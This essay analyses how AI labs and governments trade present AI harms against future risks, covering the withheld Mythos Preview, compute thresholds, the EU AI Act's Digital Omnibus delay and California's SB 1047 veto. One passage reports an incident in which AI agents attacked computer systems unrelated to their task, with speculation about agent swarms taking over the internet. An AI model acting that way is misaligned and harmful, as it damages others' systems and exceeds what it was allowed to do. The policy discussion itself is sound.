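# Present harms against future risks: how AI laboratories and governments have chosen between them

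## What near harms and far risks are, and how a decision can trade one for the other

AI laboratories and governments sometimes accept a present harm to reduce a larger but less certain danger, and sometimes they do the reverse. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, finished Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, while other defenders had to wait.

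The wait gave the partners time to repair widely used software before attackers had a tool of the same strength, but it left everybody outside the group defending their systems with weaker tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives this reasoning, and adds that the company's own safety policy did not require the decision. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. It also announced access for about 150 more organisations, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The wait was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a public version with safeguards on 9 June. Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, had called the extra time for trusted teams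 "a reasonable trade-off".

A near harm is damage that AI is causing now or will predictably cause soon, such as discrimination by hiring software, sexual deepfakes, fraud, or injury to a vulnerable person who confides in a chatbot. A far risk is a severe harm that has not yet happened and whose probability people dispute, such as a mass-casualty attack aided by AI or the loss of human control over AI systems. A decision involves a time-horizon conflict when it reduces far risk but adds to near harm or gives up present benefits, or when it does the reverse.

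### Four things that "near" and "far" run together

The definition of a far risk contains no date, but in ordinary use "near" and "far" mix up when a harm would come, how good the evidence for it is, how large it is and who bears it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticised a similar confusion in AI ethics. They separated how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are, and treated each as a matter of degree. Their example is a dispute between the computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Etzioni answered Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon, and the two disagreed about whether work on the problem was worth doing now.

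Timing is also an unreliable way to separate near harms from far risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that injustices spread by present systems could leave inequalities that last for generations or become permanent. Some laboratory leaders now say severe risks could be months away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

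*The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), written a month later, grants that existential risk "deserves some attention" but objects to the fixation on it. The harms it lists include chatbots that encouraged suicide and an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed more than 100 children and which Grossman blames on over-reliance on AI targeting. Near harms, then, are not always small. Grossman and Amodei disagree mainly about how much one may infer from an incident in which, as Amodei says, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, rather than about when harms will occur. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) takes the other side of that argument, faulting some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

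The people who had to wait for Mythos Preview were largely the people the wait protected, since nearly everyone depends on the software that the partners were repairing. Often the people harmed and the people protected do not overlap in this way. If biased software rejects an applicant this year and a laboratory prevents a disaster in 2030, the applicant benefits along with everyone else but gets nothing to make up for the rejection.

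### When the conflict is real

As a rough test, a measure against a far risk involves a true trade-off if removing it would reduce near harm. Withholding Mythos Preview from general release probably met this test. A general release would have given every hospital and every volunteer-run software project the same tool at once. It would also have given the tool to attackers, because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could tell them from legitimate users reliably enough.

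In other cases, a decision may or may not trade one for the other. A regulator's engineers might spend the year checking models for knowledge of biological weapons. This work doesn't make hiring software more biased, but it leaves the engineers no time for anything else. Cancelling the checks would help job applicants only if somebody then moved the engineers to hiring software. Near harms and far risks compete here for money or attention, and it takes evidence to show whether work on one really draws resources from the other. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from a company that develops models, warns that rules based on computing power could have this effect.

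Some measures address both near harms and far risks. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. They can use the same procedures to check whether the model produces toxic output, how easily a user can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it holds.

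People sometimes claim a conflict where none exists. A country can forbid biased hiring software and also make developers test their largest models for weapons knowledge. Anyone who offers one of these rules as a reason to drop the other has to show that they draw on the same staff or budget. Critics often question motives. Tokson and colleagues criticise executives who talk only of long-term risks while fighting regulation today, and Grossman thinks apocalyptic stories are useful to people who oppose the proven ways of handling disruptive technology. Both criticisms may be right about particular people, but they don't show that the risks themselves compete.

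### Choices that cannot be undone

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because the copies are on machines the company does not control. This affects how long it is worth waiting before a release, even when the odds of harm are the same.

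A simplified sum makes the point. Suppose a release does good worth *B* if the model is safe, and that with probability *p* it is not safe. Finding out beforehand means a delay that costs *c*. If the developer can withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, an unsafe release costs a small loss *s*; if not, it costs the full loss *L*. Then:

- releasing now, with withdrawal possible, is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *ps*
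- releasing now, with withdrawal impossible, is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*
- waiting, and then releasing only a safe model, is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*

Waiting is better when *c* is less than *ps* for a reversible release, or less than *pL* for an irreversible one. If *p* is 5%, *s* is 20 and *L* is 1,000, a developer should wait when *c* is below 1 for a release it can withdraw, and below 50 for one it cannot.

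This calculation assumes that people learn something during the delay and that nobody else releases the same thing in the meantime. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have failed the first condition because the models of that time were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people, so studying them would have been like researching human psychology on bacteria. As for the second, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a developer can end a delay when the harm grows too great, whereas it can't withdraw open weights after releasing them.

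The same reasoning applies to rules. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept precautionary duties for very large models, provided that regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary.

### The main camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos about AI, one from each camp. The sample is small and manifestos exaggerate, but the contrast is useful.

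The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is among those who put documented harms first. It wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and it defends refusing harmful systems even when they are feasible. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) takes a similar view and ranks risks by evidence, timing and tractability, placing lost jobs, bias and concentrated power well above superintelligence. This approach has much in its favour: the victims exist, the remedies are often known, and a sufficiently frightening speculation can otherwise justify almost anything. But a ranking by evidence will always put last a harm that can happen only once. Evidence also changes. In November 2025 El Louadi listed self-improving AI as unobserved; by September 2026 Amodei reported that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving progress and that the process was starting across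 the industry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives priority to preventing catastrophe. It expects a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to "disempower and wipe out humanity", and it asks for an international halt or strict controls, with an "off switch". It argues that the harm would be vast and that, unlike after most disasters, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake. Critics answer that one cannot work usefully on a problem so remote. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That objection was easier to make before there were capable models to study. A more lasting objection is that a large enough imagined loss outweighs every present concern at almost any probability, so the decision depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure well.

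The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees delay as the danger. He wrote in his 2023 manifesto, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth," and he presents regulation there mainly as an obstacle. Many people who reject that conclusion share part of his concern. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development but considers a stop undesirable, because of the benefits and because authoritarian states might get there first. The disagreement depends partly on whether a delay destroys benefits or postpones them. That distinction makes no difference to a patient who is dying now, but it matters greatly to most of the people who will ever benefit.

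Tokson and colleagues, three law professors, argue that the choice between present and future harms is a false one. They see little reason to think that addressing one category of risk will hinder work on another, and they expect rules against immediate harms to help prepare for later ones. This is convincing for red teaming, but it does not fit Mythos Preview, where protecting against one danger meant denying people a defence against another. They also count it as an advantage that some laws on immediate harms might deter open-source development, which people who value open models would see as a drawback.

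None of these positions sets a limit on acceptable risk, as other industries do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies appeared to have no clear limits of this sort. Whoever sets one would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty.

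### Frontier models and the computing power behind them

Laws against far risks mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that the term has no agreed definition and that three are in use, based on capability relative to the best existing models, on dangerous capability, and on the computing power used in training. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a developer has extra legal duties. Legislators have favoured this approach because a company can tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold.

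Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *UberWeb* (2026) uses the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words on which the model trains. For each token, a parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computer works out how to correct it. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

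6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so about 200,000 of them would need a week at full speed to do the job. The total is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's 10²⁶.

A model's total size alone does not predict whether its training compute will cross either threshold. Trinity Large, another model in the *UberWeb* comparison, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. The formula includes only these active parameters, so it gives a training compute of about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below both thresholds.

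The case for such thresholds is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler observe that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that the firms renting out the chips can verify it without seeing the model, and that more compute costs more money, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. More compute also tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Because these relationships are imperfect, they would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models need proper testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute.

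The compute filter is nearly useless for near harms, because a program that needs little compute can unfairly reject thousands of job applicants. Heim and Koessler themselves want rules on the use of AI to deal with bias and discrimination. European law also treats the two kinds of danger separately. It classes AI in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit or border control, as high-risk systems, and keeps the term systemic risk for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that no model deployed at the time met the 10²⁶ criterion in a 2023 American executive order, and concluded that such thresholds address feared future models more than the harms of existing ones. That description is fair, but whether it is a criticism depends on what other rules a country has.

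Hooker's other objection, that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, has become stronger. Better algorithms reach a given capability with less training. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists as a way to stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the compute used to run a model now matter relatively more.

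The computing used to run a model is hard to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of it might make a model below the threshold as capable as those above it, although the gains can flatten out well before that. If a legal threshold counted this computing, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on this kind of computing.

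A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A regulator that cannot hire enough people to examine them will have to raise the threshold, examine each model less closely, or take staff from other work.

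## Europe's AI Act: rules on present uses postponed, rules on the largest models kept

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both hiring software and frontier models. In July 2026, the Union postponed the duties for hiring software and most other high-risk systems by 16 months, six days before they were due to apply. It kept the duties for the largest models. The reasons for the delay were more ordinary than a choice to put future risks ahead of present harms, but the people those duties were meant to protect must still wait longer for protection.

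### The Act's two parts

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, included duties for high-risk systems in its original proposal for the Act in April 2021. These duties follow the pattern of European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must meet certain requirements before selling a risky product. Stand-alone high-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. AI also counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check (Annex I), as it may be in a surgical robot.

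The developer of a high-risk system must find and reduce its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, allow a human to oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. Organisations that use the system also have duties, such as telling people when it plays a part in decisions about them. These rules mostly address present harms. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly. The Commission says existing laws give some protection, but not enough. The Act also bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.

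Parliament and the member states added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A model that can draft a contract or write malware has no single intended use, so it fitted badly into a scheme built around uses. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and have a policy for respecting copyright. A developer whose model carries systemic risk must also test it, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

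The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, estimated with the formula in the previous section, exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* outlines its three chapters, on documentation, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a developer must always assess:

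- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the developer estimates likelihood and severity and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Most of these risks are distant, but according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must also look for risks to public health, fundamental rights and society. The examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. A developer might therefore have to consider whether its model discriminates on a large scale, but the Code does not regulate how a particular employer uses that model to sort job applications.

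### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, began as a Commission proposal of 19 November 2025. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but settled in May after disagreeing about the rules for AI in products. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

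| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Same duties, for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems and AI-made child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
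| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For many systems the postponement will last longer than these dates suggest, because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market on the starting date. A company that has sold even one unit by then may go on selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act already had an exemption of this kind, but the later starting date extends it to systems that companies launch between August 2026 and December 2027. The exemption may prove narrower than it looks, because software changes often and it is unclear which updates will count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

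The Omnibus also weakened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of such knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission had wanted to remove the binding duty on companies.

The law became stricter about present harms in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, such as "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to companies that sell a system for either purpose, and to companies that lack reasonable safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result of their system. An organisation or professional that uses any AI system to make such material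 also breaks the law, whatever safeguards the system has, but the Act does not cover purely personal use. Companies may still develop the underlying image technology, and the ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or other unrealistic depictions.

The Commission's original list of amendments did not include such a ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that a Commission review identified the gap in May 2026, and the final text added the ban.

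### Missing standards and other reasons

The Union says it postponed the rules because what companies and regulators needed to apply them was not ready. European product law normally leaves technical detail to standards bodies, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in 2023 and again in 2025, but the standards bodies were late. All 27 member states should have named their authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that only five had notified the Commission of their contact points for supervision, with three more provisional. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026, and consultation on them ran until ten days before the duties were due to start.

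The case for some delay was strong, because a small company selling recruitment software that spring had no standard to follow, no final guidance on whether the law covered it and, in many countries, no authority to ask.

The lateness of the standards was a weaker argument for this delay. In slides for national officials (Council of the EU, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025), the Commission pointed out that the standards are voluntary and that companies can comply without them. The Code of Practice was also late, due on 2 May 2025 but published on 10 July, yet the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. The Code also gives companies less legal protection than a standard would, because following it creates no presumption that they comply.

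The two cases differed in that the Code was published three weeks before the deadline, while the standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. But developers of large models also had a gentler start. They had a year before enforcement began, as Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* notes, and two years for models already on sale. The Union could have given makers of high-risk systems a similar start, with duties from August 2026 and fines a year later.

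The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. Duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and duties for AI in products 12 months after, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates. This gave companies certainty, but if the standards are ready in January 2027, job applicants will still have to wait until December for protection that could have begun in July under the Commission's plan.

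Competitiveness was a reason from the beginning. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), opens with a programme to strengthen Europe's economy and lighten regulatory burdens. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the law to the report on European competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation was holding companies back. The Commission's slides in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) describe simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness".

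The number of companies affected probably mattered too. Delaying the high-risk duties relieves far more European businesses than delaying the systemic-risk duties would, because the high-risk duties apply to every company that sells hiring or credit software in the Union and, in part, to the employers and banks that use it. The systemic-risk duties apply to the few developers that can afford training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, many of which are American or Chinese.

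The influence of lobbying is harder to assess. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay but complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The threshold stayed the same, so the largest technology companies got the delay, which many smaller firms also wanted, but not the higher threshold, which mattered mainly to them. This is some evidence that they did not dictate the result, but it is little help in judging how much their support for the delay mattered.

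Nobody seems to have weighed the savings against the harm. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It estimated that the proposal as a whole would save between €297 million and €433 million. It expected no change to fundamental rights, because the amendments did not alter which systems are regulated or the requirements for them. That is roughly true of the law as it will stand in 2028, but it leaves out the people whom these systems are used to assess before then.

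The Commission could have roughly compared the savings with the harm that the postponed duties would have prevented. If a wrongful rejection costs a job applicant €5,000 in lost pay, the higher savings estimate, which covers all the amendments and not just the delay, equals the cost of about 87,000 wrongful rejections across the Union. It would be hard to estimate how many of these the duties would have prevented, and a full comparison would also include harms in lending, schooling and policing. The Commission also had other options to compare, including a shorter delay or duties without fines.

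### Whether this was a choice between horizons

Removing the duties for the largest models would not have reduced near harm, so keeping them involved no true trade-off by the previous section's test. Abolishing them in 2025 would not have brought the standards for hiring software any closer to completion. Postponing the high-risk duties did not make a catastrophe less likely either, and the Union did not give that as a reason. The delay saved money and administrative effort, and the Union put those savings ahead of reducing near harm. The rules on far risk remained because they were already in force and applied to few companies.

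The ban on nudifiers supports this reading. If legislators had simply cared more about future risks, they would not have added a rule against a present harm and given companies only four months to comply. They also required "reasonable and adequate" safeguards without waiting for a technical standard to define them. But a ban on one kind of image is much simpler than a system of duties on data, documentation and oversight.

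The two sets of rules could still compete for staff. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, produced the Code in mid-2025, while the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft a year later. Work on the models may have taken priority, although other bodies were responsible for the standards that caused most of the trouble. The Omnibus now also makes the AI Office responsible for many applications developed by the same company as the model they run on. The Commission expected to need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of them moved from other work. If it cannot recruit the rest, it may have to divide too few people between inspecting hiring tools and checking frontier models.

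### An applicant rejected in early 2027

Suppose a private employer uses a screening system to rank job applications, and in February 2027 a recruiter glances at the list and rejects everyone in the bottom half. One rejected applicant suspects the system ranked her lower because of a career gap when she had children.

Under the original timetable, a newly marketed system of this kind would have had to meet the requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The employer would have had to tell her it was using the system. She would also have had a right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* allows a person whom such a decision significantly harms to ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

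A job applicant rejected with the help of an AI system in February 2027 cannot yet use the Act's right to an explanation. The right is formally in force, but it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. In slides from December 2025, the Commission acknowledged that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and the right has no practical effect. The final law kept that structure. This part of the delay is the hardest to justify by missing technical standards, since an employer doesn't need one to explain why it rejected someone. The Union could have let the classification rules apply in 2026 and postponed only the technical requirements, though without final guidelines there would have been disputes about which systems were high-risk.

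European equality law still forbids discrimination in hiring, whether or not a computer does it, so a rejected applicant can sue, but evidence is hard to get. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge an algorithm's unfair or mistaken decision if they cannot see why it was made.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may help her to find out. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions whether the AI Act's right adds much to the GDPR's equivalent. But the GDPR's right covers decisions made solely by automated means, and this employer will answer that a recruiter made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw heavily on it, so she might win that argument, perhaps after years in court.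 She would not have needed to make it under the AI Act, whose right covers any decision based on the system's output.

If the system had also judged her emotions from a video interview, the ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply. The company that made the system may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, because the Omnibus widened that permission, but it has no duty to look for bias until December 2027. If the system runs on a frontier model, that model's developer is already required to have assessed the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, but that assessment does not help her.

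Even in 2028, the employer might not owe her an explanation. If it is still using the same system with its design unchanged, the exemption for older systems applies, and as worded, that exemption covers everyone who operates the system.

### The critics and the replies

Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, called the proposal a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate", according to Euronews. He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan, or raise an insurance premium based on predicted health, without that person's knowledge or consent. The Commission answers that the delay removes no requirement, and that without standards or authorities the rules would have been expensive to follow and uneven in effect. The Omnibus also did not create the situation Norwood describes, since these duties had never applied, but it did take away the date on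 which they were due to start protecting people.

Other critics doubt the economic benefit. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider digital package simplistic and one-sided, and warns that some amendments could add to legal uncertainty. It also suggests that looser rules might strengthen foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. In the AI part of the package, that danger seems greater for high-risk applications than for frontier models, whose rules have not loosened.

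The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Act from the opposite side, arguing that it overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only delayed the problem. That is a little harsh, because the Omnibus moves machinery from the main scheme to its own safety law, narrows the definition of a safety component, and allows the Commission to lift requirements that duplicate other product rules. But Raposo is largely right about stand-alone systems such as hiring software, which will face much the same duties once the rules take effect.

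CCIA's complaint about the threshold is also partly justified, because a fixed threshold covers more models each year. The Commission can raise it at any time but has not yet done so. For high-risk systems, the more immediate concern is another postponement. The new law requires the Commission to have support in place in good time, but some of the promised guidance is not due until August 2027, four months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

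## California's 2024 veto and the American frontier laws that followed

The European Union kept its rules for the largest models partly because they were already in force. California had no such rules in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to create them. That month he also signed more than a dozen laws on deepfakes and other present uses of AI. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on frontier models. New York then largely copied it, and members of Congress borrowed its definitions.

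### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in computing to train. As computing became cheaper, a company could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP for less than $100 million and stay outside the law. The bill aimed chiefly to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision.

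The bill required developers to write a safety plan and secure the model against theft before training it. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes a further requirement that they have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training. Before release, developers had to test whether the model could cause or materially assist one of the listed harms, take reasonable care to prevent that, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

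The attorney general could sue over a violation that caused death, injury or damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or at least $10 million and $30 million for any model the bill covered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers directly control. It therefore did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

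OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign against the bill, which would have become a de facto national standard without a federal law.

### The veto message

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by size. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, and that the public might get a false sense of security. He was right that small models can be dangerous. A model trained only on biological sequences can use a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP and still help somebody design a pathogen. But this is a reason to add rules for small models. A law that misses some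 dangerous models still reduces risk unless it makes people careless about the rest, and Newsom gave no evidence that it would.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Judging a system by its use is the right approach to present harms. The same model may summarise meeting notes or rank job applicants, and only the second use can stop somebody from getting a job, which is why European law classes systems by use. This approach works badly for the harms SB 1047 was about. The model that summarises notes will also answer a request for help with a weapon, and its developer can't know at the time of release which user will make that request.

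Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. These positions are compatible, since researchers can measure how quickly dangerous capabilities grow before a catastrophe happens. But the companies held most of the evidence, and SB 1047's tests, audits and incident reports would have given the state some of it.

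Newsom also asked for adaptability, which the bill partly provided. It would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million condition could be adjusted only for inflation.

Newsom's remaining concern was that the bill would curtail innovation that serves the public. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A company spending $100 million on one training run could easily afford an auditor. The bill's release standard was a more serious concern, because nobody knew what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, and a cautious developer might have withheld useful models. Newsom did not quantify either the innovation at stake or the risk in his veto message.

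### The laws he signed that month

Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that he counted 17 and that the laws mainly concerned deepfakes and digital likeness. One made it a crime to create and distribute realistic sexual images of an identifiable person in order to cause serious distress. Another protected performers from vague contracts that let a studio replace them with a digital copy, and a third stopped health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to software alone.

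These laws addressed harms that already had victims, but that did not protect every law from legal challenge. Within about two weeks of Newsom signing a law on election deepfakes, a federal judge blocked most of it because it probably violated free speech. The state also gained little protection outside health insurance in the "critical decision-making" that Newsom accused SB 1047 of ignoring, because AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by automated decisions, had stalled in the legislature at the end of August.

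Newsom could have signed SB 1047 along with the other bills. The veto did not help women whose faces appeared in sexual deepfakes, who would have lost nothing had he signed the bill. If he was choosing between the present and the future, he chose the present benefits of faster innovation over protection against distant risks.

### Whether he would have signed a broader bill

Many supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. He complained that the bill left out smaller developers, though only weeks earlier he had warned of a chilling effect on them. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that widening the bill would have made a veto more likely. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who blamed lobbyists and thought Newsom would have vetoed a broader bill too, and Michael Cohen, who pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener at any time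 to extend the bill.

Newsom's actions in 2025 mostly support them. SB 53, which he signed, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and put its main duties on even fewer companies. In the same session he vetoed SB 7, which would have required human oversight when employers used AI to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that it would burden even harmless tools. SB 7 would have regulated deployment in a sensitive setting, the approach he had seemed to recommend.

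On a more charitable reading, Newsom could consistently accept in SB 53 a threshold he had rejected in SB 1047, because a threshold that catches the wrong models does less damage when the duty is to publish a document than when it is to withhold a product. Mowshowitz also found one commentator, Dean Ball, who took at least some of the veto message as sincere. Both men feared that Newsom would turn to regulating each use of AI, which they expected to burden small companies far more than SB 1047 would have. Mowshowitz added that such rules would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its licence permits.

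### SB 53: disclosure in place of liability

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other academics for advice. The group's June 2025 report recommended more disclosure, outside verification, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

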